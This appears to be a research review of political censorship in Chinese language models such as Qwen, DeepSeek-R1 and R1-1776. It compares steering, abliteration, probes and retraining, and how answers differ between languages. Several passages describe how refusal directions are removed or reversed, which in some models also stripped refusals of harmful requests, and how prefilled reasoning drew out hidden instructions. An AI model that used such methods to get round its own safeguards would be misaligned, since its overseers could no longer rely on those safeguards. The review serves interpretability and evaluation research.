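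The vector v* is v scaled so that a model is roughly certain to refuse at λ = 1. At λ = 0, models refused harmful requests about half the time. At λ = −1, Qwen2.5-7B's average probability of refusing a harmful request fell from 0.91 to 0.06 across 100 requests. At λ = 1, its probability of refusing harmless instructions rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

These tests used dangerous and harmless requests, with no political questions about China. They show that one direction can control refusal in Qwen models, but political refusals might depend on something else.

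### Skipping the reasoning

Cyberey and Evans found another sign of censorship in three reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. When tested on 1,455 prompts likely to be objectionable to the Chinese Communist Party, the models often left the reasoning section empty and went straight to the answer, which Cyberey and Evans call "thought suppression".

| Model size | Refused | Skipped the reasoning | Skipped it without refusing |
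|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25.0% | 59.8% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 32.4% | 75.3% | 43.8% |
| 32 billion parameters | 43.6% | 74.8% | 33.2% |

The distilled models refused without any reasoning in at least 95% of political refusals, but in fewer than a fifth of refusals of harmful requests. In one example of a harmful request, the model reasoned that the request might violate its guidelines and then declined. This is good evidence that the models process political and harmful requests differently, even when they refuse both.

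When a model skipped its reasoning but did not refuse, its answer often followed the Chinese government's position more closely. Prompts that led to refusals often concerned controversial historical events or criticism of leaders, while those that only suppressed reasoning tended to challenge China's sovereignty claims. Refusals and state narratives therefore seem to share an early step in these models, and the subject seems to influence which one follows.

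To find a direction for that step, Cyberey and Evans looked at the first token after the marker that opens the reasoning section. A single line break there means the model will start reasoning, and a blank line means it will close the section at once. They scored each prompt by subtracting the probability of the line break from that of the blank line, so a prompt with probabilities of 0.05 for the line break and 0.90 for the blank line would score 0.85. They used these scores as weights to compute a direction in the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting the direction made the model more likely to reason, and adding it made reasoning less likely.

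Steering also changed some answers. At λ = −1, the model listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square crackdown is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship. When asked about Taiwan's independence, the unsteered model skipped its reasoning and defended the One-China principle. The steered model reasoned and called the issue complex at λ = −0.5, and it called Taiwan an independent nation at λ = −1.5.

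These are selected examples, and there is no count of how often steering produced an accurate answer. A steered answer may also differ from the one the model would give without censorship. In the Taiwan example, the model's position kept changing as the steering became stronger, and nothing shows when steering stops removing censorship and starts pushing the model towards the opposite view.

As a control, researchers could make the model reason without steering it, by starting its output with the line break DeepSeek recommends, and compare the answers with those from steering. If the answers matched, the direction would probably do little more than start the reasoning. If forced reasoning produced propaganda where steering produced facts, the direction would also influence the content.

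The same distinction matters for R1-1776, whose training examples included reasoning. Retraining may have worked partly by making the model reason about subjects on which R1 used to skip reasoning. Counting the empty reasoning sections in both models' responses would test this. Skipped reasoning wouldn't explain all of R1's censorship, since Qiu and colleagues found 72 topics that R1 mentioned in its reasoning but left out of its final answer.

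### When narratives count as refusals

A direction computed from refusal phrases can miss much of the censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that deflections and heavily qualified responses made up 23% of four Chinese models' political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Sorting the Chinese answers by refusal phrases would put most of these responses in the answered group, together with the state narratives. Subtracting that group's average to compute the direction would then remove whatever these answers had in common with refusals.

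García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, avoided this problem by using a language model as a judge. They counted state narratives, deflections and omissions as refusals, then computed one direction at each layer for the whole group. On 340 sensitive questions, steering reduced Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking's share of censored answers from 92.4% to 23.8%. They consider the censorship fully removed because some of the remaining questions ask for help with insurrection or other serious crimes.

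This might suggest that refusals and narratives have a single mechanism, but the result is also compatible with two. If a fraction p of the censored prompts led to refusals and the rest to narratives, the difference in average activations is

Δ = p × Δ_refusal + (1 − p) × Δ_narrative

where each Δ on the right is the difference between that group and the answered prompts. Suppose p is 0.5, Δ_refusal is (2, 0) and Δ_narrative is (0, 2). Then Δ is (1, 1), so subtracting it affects both even though they are at right angles. García-Ferrero and colleagues also adjust Δ to reduce the influence of directions along which ordinary answers vary a lot, but this doesn't separate the two parts. They would need to compute a direction for each kind of answer and test whether steering with one changes the other.

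With the best direction, the 80-billion-parameter model still refused 99% of harmful requests. A simpler direction, based only on questions about China, reduced this to 81%. In two 4-billion-parameter models, even the best method reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 78% and from 99% to 55%. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent different kinds of refusal in similar ways. But the large model also has a different architecture, and testing only one large model isn't enough to show that size is the reason.

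The direction was not specific to China either. Adding it instead of subtracting it raised the model's refusal rate on questions about politics around the world from 25% to as much as 72%, with only a modest increase on general prompts. Pushing the political refusal rate close to 100% made the model refuse most ordinary requests too.

García-Ferrero and colleagues work for Multiverse Computing, which sells altered models. They report that the steered model often gave balanced answers, but they did not test whether those answers were true, and a drop in the rate of censored answers would not show whether the model had invented facts. Steering also affected non-political answers, lowering the model's score on a set of engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%.

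### Why perfect probes prove little

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a prompt from the model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. If it can separate sensitive questions from ordinary ones, the activations contain information that distinguishes them.

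In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Greg Frank trained probes on nine open-weight models from five developers. He used 24 questions on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, and 24 matched questions on other subjects. Every probe classified all 48 correctly at every layer he tested.

In the models where he ran the check, probes separated food from technology just as well. At all but the earliest layers of Qwen3-8B, they also scored 100% after he randomly shuffled the political labels. This is because Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can easily learn any labelling of 48 prompts. A straight line can divide three points in a plane into any two groups, provided the points do not all lie on one line. In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can generally do the same for up to d + 1 points.

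In a better test, Frank trained each probe on five political topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8% to 100% across the eight models. With shuffled labels, accuracy on prompts held out from training fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results, which inflates some models' scores. GLM-4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 94.8% at its best layer but averaged 78.8% across a band of middle and later layers chosen in advance.

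The activations therefore contain something that the sensitive topics share. This could be political sensitivity, but if most control questions concern other countries, a probe could also do well by detecting China. Frank's later paper, *How Alignment Routes*, provides some evidence against such a simple explanation, since the same keyword scored differently in Qwen3-8B depending on how the question framed it. A stronger control would use questions about equally controversial events in China that the government allows people to discuss.

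What the probes detect does not determine how a model answers. They scored 99.0% on the held-out topics for both Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. But when Frank asked both models sensitive questions in Chinese, human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of Qwen's answers and 9% of Phi's. GLM-4 answered 88% of the questions accurately. Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, never refused his political questions in English, although the probes could also distinguish those questions from the controls by its activations.

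A successful probe on a decensored variant would not mean that the censorship had survived, because any competent model needs to recognise that a question concerns the 1989 protests in order to answer it. Researchers need to examine "routing", Frank's term for what the model does with that information.

### Political and safety directions

Frank also asked whether political questions and dangerous requests share a direction. He computed the political direction from his 48 questions and a safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then measured their cosine similarity in five models. In Qwen3-8B, the distilled DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini, it never exceeded 0.07, so the two directions are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 (1/√4,096).

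| Model | Early layers (4–6) | Middle layers (15–18) | Later layers (26–30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.93 | 0.51 | −0.07 |

The result that makes GLM-4 look like an exception depends on the questions used. With a broader set of political prompts, the similarity at layer 6 fell from 0.93 to 0.16, and the margin of error included zero. Small samples can also be misleading. An earlier estimate for Yi gave a similarity of 0.83 based on only eight safety pairs, but the estimate fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs.

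The low values do not show that political and safety refusals are separate. Frank's political direction is the difference between two sets of subjects, and his safety direction is the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so both partly reflect what the questions are about. A model could represent the two kinds of request along different directions and still refuse them through the same mechanism.

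Frank's evidence that safety refusals and political censorship share a mechanism in Qwen3-8B is mixed. He writes that removing the safety direction also removes political censorship, but of the 48 answers he classified with that direction removed, 35% were still refusals and 23% still evaded the question. These answers came from tests at several strengths, so stronger settings might have worked better.

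The political directions did not transfer between models. Qwen3-8B's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.004 with GLM-4's, and using it on GLM-4 only reduced refusals from 5 to 4 out of 48. Frank concludes that the mechanisms are specific to each model, but a low similarity would be expected even if the mechanisms were alike, because separately trained models do not share a coordinate system. To compare the directions, researchers would first need to translate between the two models' activations, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for Qwen and Llama.

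This problem should be much smaller when comparing a model with its decensored version, because the decensored version starts with the original's coordinates. If a political direction from R1 stopped working in R1-1776, one could reasonably suspect that retraining had changed either the direction or how later layers use it.

### What removal did to the answers

Frank then removed the political direction and examined the answers from four models. According to the abstract of *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, this eliminates censorship and produces accurate output in most of them. The results for three of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, GLM-4-9B and Phi-4-mini, are much weaker. Human reviewers classified 32 answers per condition for these three models combined.

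| Type of answer | No change to the model | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 (46.9%) | 17 (53.1%) | 14 (43.8%) |
| Partly factual | 5 (15.6%) | 7 (21.9%) | 11 (34.4%) |
| Evasive, in line with the party's position | 6 (18.8%) | 4 (12.5%) | 5 (15.6%) |
| Confabulated | 5 (15.6%) | 4 (12.5%) | 2 (6.2%) |

Removing the political direction produced only two more accurate answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing the safety direction did about as well overall, with 25 accurate or partly factual answers compared with 24. The table therefore does not show that the political direction has a special role in suppressing facts.

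The models also refused few political questions to begin with. In a separate test, the DeepSeek model refused two of the 48 political questions (4.2%), Phi three (6.3%) and GLM-4 five (10.4%). Frank reports that removing the political direction eliminated these refusals, while removing directions for sentiment, formality or random variation had small, inconsistent effects. This is some evidence that the political direction matters for refusal. But removing a political direction computed from a broader set of questions reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

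Qwen3-8B was the most heavily censored of the four models and gave by far the worst answers after removal. It stopped refusing but often described the wrong event. When asked about Tiananmen Square, it described Pearl Harbor, and when asked about the Hundred Flowers Campaign, a brief political opening in 1950s China, it described Waterloo. Of 96 answers, 39% named the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% were generic filler and 19% were incoherent. Only one was accurate. Frank reports that 72% of the answers were false, but this figure evidently includes the filler.

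He concludes that Qwen3-8B's political direction is entangled with its factual knowledge. His formula suggests a simpler explanation:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

With α = 1, this removes the component along v exactly. Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B, so he reversed the component instead of removing it. If an activation has a component of 3 along v, α = 8 changes it to 3 − 8 × 3 = −21. Such an activation would rarely or never have occurred in training, and it could well make the model's answers stray from the subject. Frank reports that most refusals remained at α = 2 and disappeared at α = 8. He did not test α = 1, so it is unclear how much of the confusion came from the strength of the intervention.

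The questions Frank used to choose α also overlapped with those he used to evaluate it. To address this, he ran a follow-up, reported in the paper's appendix, with two new Tiananmen questions and eight others. Qwen3-8B refused none of the ten even before the intervention, so the follow-up can't confirm that the intervention removes refusals. In his second paper, Frank describes the original finding more cautiously, saying that removing the direction changed the output in three of the four models.

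Researchers could avoid reversing the activations by using LEACE, an established method that changes them only enough that a linear probe can no longer detect a concept. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) apply it to political refusals in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* They fit it to 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 harmful prompts on taboo subjects outside politics, which should help it remove the concept of politics without also removing the concept of harm. They study only explicit refusals and exclude what they call soft censorship, such as selective framing, so their experiment does not address state narratives.

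### Why the crosscoder feature worked better

When Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the same model, Qwen3-8B, by subtracting the crosscoder's "CCP alignment" feature, it gave a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. Intervening on Frank's political direction made it talk about Pearl Harbor instead. The results most likely differ because the two vectors represent different things.

Frank's direction is the difference between sensitive questions and controls, so it contains everything that distinguishes them, including the subject matter. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents the subject and the second represents the tendency to follow the party's position. A sensitive question has the activation (3, 1) and a control has (0, 0).

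| Intervention on (3, 1) | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the difference, α = 1 | (0, 0) | Both the subject and the political tendency disappear |
| Subtract the difference with α = 8 | (−21, −7) | Both are strongly reversed |
| Remove only the second entry | (3, 0) | The subject remains and the political tendency disappears |

A crosscoder has many features, so it can represent the subject with one and the political tendency with another. Steering with the political feature would leave the model better able to identify the event. The two are unlikely to separate perfectly, but they should separate much better than in an average difference between two lists of questions.

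The contrast may also come partly from how the researchers judged the answers. Frank's reviewers checked for wrong events and dates. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's study, Claude rated how closely the answers followed the Chinese government's position, so an answer could score well while confidently describing the wrong event. The more truthful Tiananmen answer was one example, so it does not show how often steering produced correct facts.

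A fair comparison would steer Qwen3-8B with both vectors on the same questions and at several strengths, including exact removal, and then check the answers for factual accuracy. Researchers could also improve Frank's direction by collecting many differently worded questions about one event and taking the difference between the model's average activations on the questions it refuses and on those it answers accurately. The event would largely cancel out, leaving a direction more closely related to the decision to refuse or answer.

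### From recognition to refusal

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank tried to find the parts of Qwen3-8B that turn recognition of a sensitive subject into a refusal. He concentrated on the model's 1,152 attention heads, the separate units within each attention block.

Frank took 120 sensitive prompts with matched controls and, for each of ten promising heads, swapped the head's activation between the two. If putting the control's activation into the sensitive prompt makes the model's predictions more like those for the control, the head carries information that helps cause the difference in predictions. Putting the sensitive prompt's activation into the control tests whether the head alone can start to produce that difference. One head in layer 17 was the best candidate for a trigger.

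Swapping the head's activation had a tiny effect, closing 1.13% of the gap in one direction and producing 0.34% of it in the other. None of 10,000 randomised comparisons matched the combined effect, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The head focused on the sensitive words in a prompt, and disabling it reduced how much five out of six later heads contributed to refusal. Frank compares it to a gate that starts a process, with heads in later layers amplifying the signal.

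This suggests that the signal distinguishing sensitive prompts forms around layers 15 and 16, before the gate acts at layer 17. Some of the most influential later heads are in layers 22 and 23. The feed-forward blocks account for about 23% of the direct effect Frank measured, but he hasn't worked out which of their features matter.

When Frank steered Qwen3-8B at the layer where it detects sensitive subjects, refusals of Tiananmen questions fell steadily from 100% to 0%. This was a narrow test, because the unsteered model refused only nine of the 120 prompts, including all eight about Tiananmen Square. Language-model judges classified the answers that replaced the refusals as evasive or factual. Frank treats this classification as exploratory because he compared the judges with human reviewers only on whether they could tell refusals from other answers.

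Even where refusal starts at a few heads, removing it may require a broader change. Frank tested refusals of dangerous requests in Phi-4-mini. Disabling the head with the strongest effect left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while disabling ten heads across several layers left 8. A retrained variant might therefore differ from its original in many later heads even if only a few heads trigger the censorship, and the heads whose weights changed most may not be the ones that started the refusal.

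### Three directions in Qwen3.5-9B

Qwen3.5-9B is useful for studying state narratives because it almost never refuses political questions outright. In a blog study of the model published in May 2026, the pseudonymous researcher @BtwIUseSystemd separated political censorship into three directions, one for the sensitive topic, one for refusal and one for the style of the answer. A model can vary along each direction separately, so recognising a sensitive topic need not determine which kind of censored answer it gives.

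The models deflect questions about Tiananmen Square but answer questions on other sensitive topics with a state narrative. The distilled DeepSeek models behaved similarly, tending to refuse questions about historical events and to answer those about sovereignty with the government's position.

The study also distinguishes the layers that compute the decision from the later layers that turn it into text. *The Neurons That Decide What to Lie About* (Herm-an's Workshop, 2026), a blog post about the study, describes these as two halves of a circuit. Intervening in the decision layers could change which kind of answer the model gives, while intervening in the later layers might change only the wording, so that the model still deflects but sounds less like it is refusing.

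The blog post also describes "a very clean off switch", which seems too strong. When the researcher steered too far, the model switched to another trained template instead of giving the facts. In one case, it answered a question about Kosovo with its usual response about Taiwan. It had evidently reused a familiar answer about disputed territory rather than revealed a suppressed view of Kosovo.

Researchers who steer a model until it stops deflecting could easily mistake such a template for its uncensored opinion. They can guard against this by testing many steering strengths and including questions for which the template is plainly wrong. If the steered model says that Kosovo is part of China, its answer about Taiwan at the same strength is poor evidence of what it would say without censorship.

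The study has one author, covers one model and has not been independently replicated, so the exact layers and number of directions are uncertain. Its overall findings resemble Frank's account of Qwen3-8B, in which recognition comes before the choice of response. However, the two models belong to the same family, and other developers may have trained censorship into their models differently.

### One mechanism or two

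The evidence best fits a partly shared mechanism. In this account, the models first detect a sensitive subject, which influences whether they refuse, deflect or give a state narrative, and later processing differs between these responses. The distilled DeepSeek models skip their reasoning before both refusals and narratives. In Qwen3-8B, steering with one crosscoder feature affected both. These results are hard to explain if the two forms of censorship are completely separate.

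The abliterated copies of Qwen2 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next refused far less than their originals but kept some state narratives, which is just as hard to explain with a single mechanism for both.

The three possibilities lead to different predictions about variants. The last column covers a hypothetical variant retrained only on questions the original refused.

| Structure in the original | Abliterated variant | Variant retrained on refused questions |
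|---|---|---|
| One mechanism for refusals and narratives | Both should largely disappear | Narratives on other subjects should weaken too |
| Separate mechanisms | Refusals should disappear and narratives remain | Narratives on other subjects should remain |
| Shared recognition with separate responses | Narratives should remain if the edit affects only the refusal response | The result depends on whether training changes recognition or only the response |

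Under the shared account, the effect of abliteration depends heavily on the prompts used to compute the direction. A direction computed from dangerous requests would mostly affect refusal itself, so the variant might answer with a state narrative it had already learned. A direction computed from political questions could affect the earlier step and weaken both forms of censorship, but it might also remove information about the subject, as may have happened in Frank's experiment. The safest choice would be a direction that separates censored answers from factual ones on the same subject.

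The prediction is less certain for retrained variants because training can act at either stage. It might weaken the link between recognising a sensitive subject and giving any kind of censored answer. In that case, a model retrained to discuss Tiananmen Square should also become more factual about Xinjiang, even if the training data has no examples about Xinjiang. If training only teaches the model a new response to questions about Tiananmen Square, its answers about Xinjiang should stay the same.

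Researchers could test this by retraining two copies of Qwen3-8B, one only on Tiananmen questions that it refuses and the other only on Tibet questions that it answers with a state narrative. They would then test each copy on both subjects. If both copies improved on both subjects, the training would probably have changed something that refusals and narratives share. If each improved only on its own subject, researchers could train another copy on one narrative topic and test it on a second, to learn whether the training had failed to carry over because the type of response differed or only because the topic did.

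## Whether decensored models change their viewpoint or only answer more often

To find out whether decensoring changed a model's viewpoint, researchers need to measure separately how often it refuses, how accurate its answers are and whose account they give. If they counted only refusals, they would score an answer that repeats a state narrative as a success.

### Refusal, accuracy and viewpoint

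Accuracy and viewpoint overlap, but a model can be accurate and still follow the Chinese government's account, as when it answers a question about detention in Xinjiang with true figures on the region's economic growth. A model can also be hostile to the government and get the facts wrong.

In a hypothetical example, researchers give an original model 100 sensitive prompts. It refuses 60, gives the state narrative on 30 and answers 10 accurately, so 75% of its 40 answers are state narratives. The decensored variant answers all 100. If the 60 new answers split in the same proportion, 45 are state narratives and 15 are accurate, for totals of 75 and 25. The number of state narratives has more than doubled, but the viewpoint among the answers is unchanged, since 75% are still state narratives.

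A variant with no refusals could also produce quite different totals.

| Invented example, 100 prompts | Original | Freed answers split as before | Freed answers all accurate | Earlier answers change too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State narratives | 30 | 75 | 30 | 5 |
| Accurate answers | 10 | 25 | 70 | 95 |
| Narratives as a share of answers | 75% | 75% | 30% | 5% |

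If all the answers to previously refused prompts were accurate, narratives would fall to 30% of the total. But the model would still give the same 30 narratives, so its account of the subjects it already discussed would not have changed. Only the last column shows a change in that account. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart by comparing the two versions prompt by prompt and reporting the prompts the original refused separately from those it answered.

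Viewpoint is the hardest of the three to measure, because many political questions have no agreed neutral answer. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures how far a model's answers deviate from those of a group of baseline models. On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, DeepSeek-R1 deviated more than the baselines in all ten categories, but it did not deviate significantly on 100 questions about sensitive US politics.

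The baselines were mostly Western, and the paper acknowledges that Chinese baselines could give different results. This matters for retrained variants, because one that learned its answers from a Western model would probably score close to the Western baselines even where it had copied that model's mistakes.

The paper also tested a copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service, and that copy did not show the deviation on Chinese subjects. Researchers who test an original on one host and its decensored variant on another could therefore mistake a difference between the hosts for an effect of decensoring.

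### R1-1776 in English

In outside tests, R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained version of R1, rarely refuses in English. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that in Perplexity's own test, R1 censored or evaded about 85% of prompts and R1-1776 none. Naseh and colleagues then tested R1-1776 on the 10,030 English prompts they had collected because R1 censored them. It refused none and gave none of R1's stock positive answers about China. However, their categories cover only refusals and formulaic answers, so a slanted answer in less formulaic language would not count as censored.

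Microsoft's test on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages gave a similar result. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues reported in the company's announcement that R1-1776 answered 99.1% of the prompts. Microsoft's own variant, MAI-DS-R1, did about as well and answered 2.2 times as many prompts as the original R1, which implies that R1 already answered about 45% of the prompts on these topics.

The evidence on accuracy is less favourable to R1-1776, but easy to misread. Naseh and colleagues sampled 600 of their prompts and asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, whether R1-1776 or the original R1 gave the more accurate answer once the researchers had bypassed the original's censorship. They also had GPT-4.1 judge which answer was closer to that of a third OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased.

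| Question for the judge | Judge | Preferred R1-1776 | Preferred the original R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more accurate? | GPT-4.1 | 41.8% | 58.2% |
| Which answer is more accurate? | o3 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Which answer is closer to o3-mini-high's? | GPT-4.1 | 30.2% | 69.8% |

GPT-4.1 preferred R1-1776's answer in 41.8% of pairs. This figure does not measure how many of R1-1776's answers were accurate, because both answers in a pair could be accurate, or neither. With 600 pairs, chance would rarely move an even split by more than about four points, so the judges' preference for R1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

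The comparison suggests that R1 already had the information to answer many of these prompts, and that Perplexity's training produced answers somewhat less accurate than those R1 could give. Ordinary users wouldn't see those R1 answers, since the model would normally have censored these prompts. The judges may also have responded partly to style. Hassan and colleagues describe R1-1776's answers as templated and factual, but sometimes less relevant to the question. Even allowing for Microsoft's interest in its own variant, a judge could easily mark down such answers.

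When asked about the dissident Qin Yongmin, R1-1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. According to its explanation, Qin became active in the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and signed Charter 08 but did not write it. R1-1776 seems to have given Qin roles he did not have in the best-known events of Chinese dissent. The answer is neither a refusal nor state propaganda, so tests for those would not catch its errors. This is a single example, and Naseh and colleagues do not report how often such mistakes occurred.

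Agreement with o3-mini-high doesn't show whose account R1-1776 gives, because it measures how much the answers differ from the reference but not in what way. R1-1776 could be further from the reference because it is closer to Beijing's account, because it is more critical of Beijing, or because it organises its answers differently. The result is also harder to interpret because the judge and the reference model come from the same developer.

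### R1-1776 in Chinese

R1-1776 seems to have changed much less in Chinese. The China Media Project, a research organisation, tested Perplexity's free version soon after its release. Its *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the model handled most contentious subjects with more nuance in English, but that its Chinese answers were "largely unaltered". In Chinese, it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China since ancient times. On human rights abuses in Xinjiang, it praised the Chinese government's record and attributed the accusations to politically motivated foreign forces.

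These answers resemble the column of the invented example in which the freed answers split as before. The model answers the question, which a refusal count would record as a success, but it still gives the government's account. The article gives examples but not the number of questions asked or how often each kind of answer occurred.

The pseudonymous developer xlr8harder also found outright refusals when putting 50 politically sensitive requests to R1-1776 in Chinese. The model refused a high number of them, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. The developer used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to translate the requests and could not check the translations.

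This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's figure. If R1-1776 left 0.9% of 3,300 prompts unanswered, it left about 30. If the prompts were split equally among the 11 languages, about 300 were in Chinese, and even if those included all 30 unanswered prompts, the refusal rate in Chinese would be only 10%. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different kinds of request, but differences in hosting could also have contributed.

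Xlr8harder's explanation is "generalization failure", meaning that what a model learns in one language does not fully carry over to another. Perplexity's training prompts were multilingual, so they probably included some Chinese, but the company has not published how much. If most were in English, R1-1776 might have learned a new way of answering English questions while keeping much of its old behaviour in Chinese. Describing the model as having a single viewpoint would then be misleading.

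An answer can also combine two accounts. The California company Bespoke Labs derived Bespoke-Stratos-32B from R1. When the China Media Project asked the model about Taiwan, it recommended an open mind and respect for differing perspectives, then immediately added that Taiwan was an integral part of Chinese territory. Putting each answer into a single category would hide this combination. Researchers could instead score separately whether an answer includes the relevant facts and whether it endorses the Chinese government's position.

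### How language changes the originals

A gap between English and Chinese answers does not necessarily come from decensoring, because many originals have one too. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank reports that GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of his English questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. It refused three or four of the 16 Chinese questions (his tables give different counts), and its other Chinese answers leaned noticeably towards the official line. The Chinese questions were all accusatory or provocative, while the English set also included milder ones. But GLM-Z1 had answered provocative questions about Tiananmen Square in English, so tone alone can't explain the gap.

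DeepSeek's R1-0528, a May 2025 update to R1, shows a similar pattern. SpeechMap, a non-profit project that tests what models will discuss, put 50 sensitive questions to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish. According to the China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), R1-0528 gave a complete answer to only one of the 50 questions in Chinese but remained relatively open in English. The gap extended to subjects outside China. When the China Media Project asked about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, the model replied in detail in English, but in Chinese it answered that China does not comment on US domestic affairs.

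The difference was smaller for territorial claims. English answers from both R1 and R1-0528 included the claim that Arunachal Pradesh, which India administers, had been part of China since ancient times. An English-only test could therefore show much less censorship than a Chinese-language test on some subjects and about the same amount on others.

Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 English prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They had kept only prompts that R1 censored in English, so the English figure is 100% by design and the figures for other languages look lower by comparison. Only 0.02% of the censored Chinese answers were explicit refusals, so an edit that removed only refusals would leave nearly all of these answers censored.

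Qwen's answers can be more slanted in English than in Chinese. The China Media Project asked Qwen in English, Chinese and Danish whether negative international opinion about China threatened the country's national security. Lingua Sinica's summary of the test, *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, reports that the English answers contained more prepared statements in the style of the foreign ministry, while the Chinese and Danish answers discussed more openly how China tries to manage public opinion. China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025) argues against the assumption that propaganda mainly affects Chinese-language answers, but one question is weak evidence that English speakers are a special target.

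*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, found that chatbots from DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The tests used online services, so filters outside the models may have made the answers more uniform than those of downloaded copies.

The effect also appears in models from outside China. Lin and Blachez (2026), writing for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 leading AI tools, including ChatGPT, with ten false claims that favour China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the tools' reliance on Mandarin sources, many of which carry Chinese state content.

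A decensored variant could therefore give more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English even if no deliberate censorship remained. To measure the effect of decensoring, researchers should compare the variant with its original in each language. They should also put the same questions to a Western model to estimate roughly how large the gap between languages would be without political censorship by the developer.

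### From refusal to narrative

Newer Qwen models may have few refusals left to remove. Frank asked models from three Qwen generations 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored each answer that wasn't a refusal on a scale from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (pure party talking points).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average narrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
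| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6.2%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

All four models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western subjects, such as the 1970 shootings of students at Kent State University in Ohio, so the high scores on China don't reflect a general habit of defending governments. Qwen3.5 has almost no refusals to remove, so an edit that only stopped refusals would leave it as slanted as before.

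The sample is too small to establish the trend in refusals. A model that refused one question in six would refuse none of 16 questions about 5% of the time. If Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were equally likely to refuse, a split as uneven as four refusals to none would occur about one time in ten. The refusal rate also rose before it fell, and the models differ in size as well as generation. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short censorship scripts that Gemini also labelled as resembling refusals, so its count of zero depends on how refusal is defined.

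Frank's wider survey of 46 models shows how unreliable small samples can be. He compared how often each model censored questions about China and matching questions about the West. Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored questions about China 88 percentage points more often when he used eight questions of each kind, but 9 points more often when he used 32. Baidu's Ernie went from censoring questions about the West 50 points more often to censoring questions about China 74 points more often.

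The narrative scores are more convincing than the refusal counts, because all four Qwen models scored above 4. SpeechMap's data on DeepSeek's models give some independent support for a move away from factual answers. The share of complete answers in Chinese fell from 52% for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 30% for R1 in January 2025 and 2% for R1-0528 in May. Most of R1-0528's answers were evasive rather than outright refusals. SpeechMap's "evasive" category includes government slogans, so its figures do not separate deflection from state narrative.

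China Media Project suggests that DeepSeek tightened censorship in its models after they became successful and local governments in China began to use them. This is plausible, but the article gives no direct evidence that the authorities told DeepSeek to do so.

Qwen models still refuse some questions. The version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that Ko tested usually refused when asked about 1989. CBS News also found that Qwen often refused questions about Tiananmen Square, though it did not refuse one about forced labour camps. A test made up mainly of questions about 1989 would therefore overstate how much refusal matters on other topics.

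Slanted answers can also appear on questions that few people would consider sensitive. In *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, Colville asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation. He wrote the opening of the model's reasoning himself, with a sentence about what its fine-tuning had taught it to say about China and the start of a list. Each time, the model completed the list with the same instructions to stay positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid criticism.

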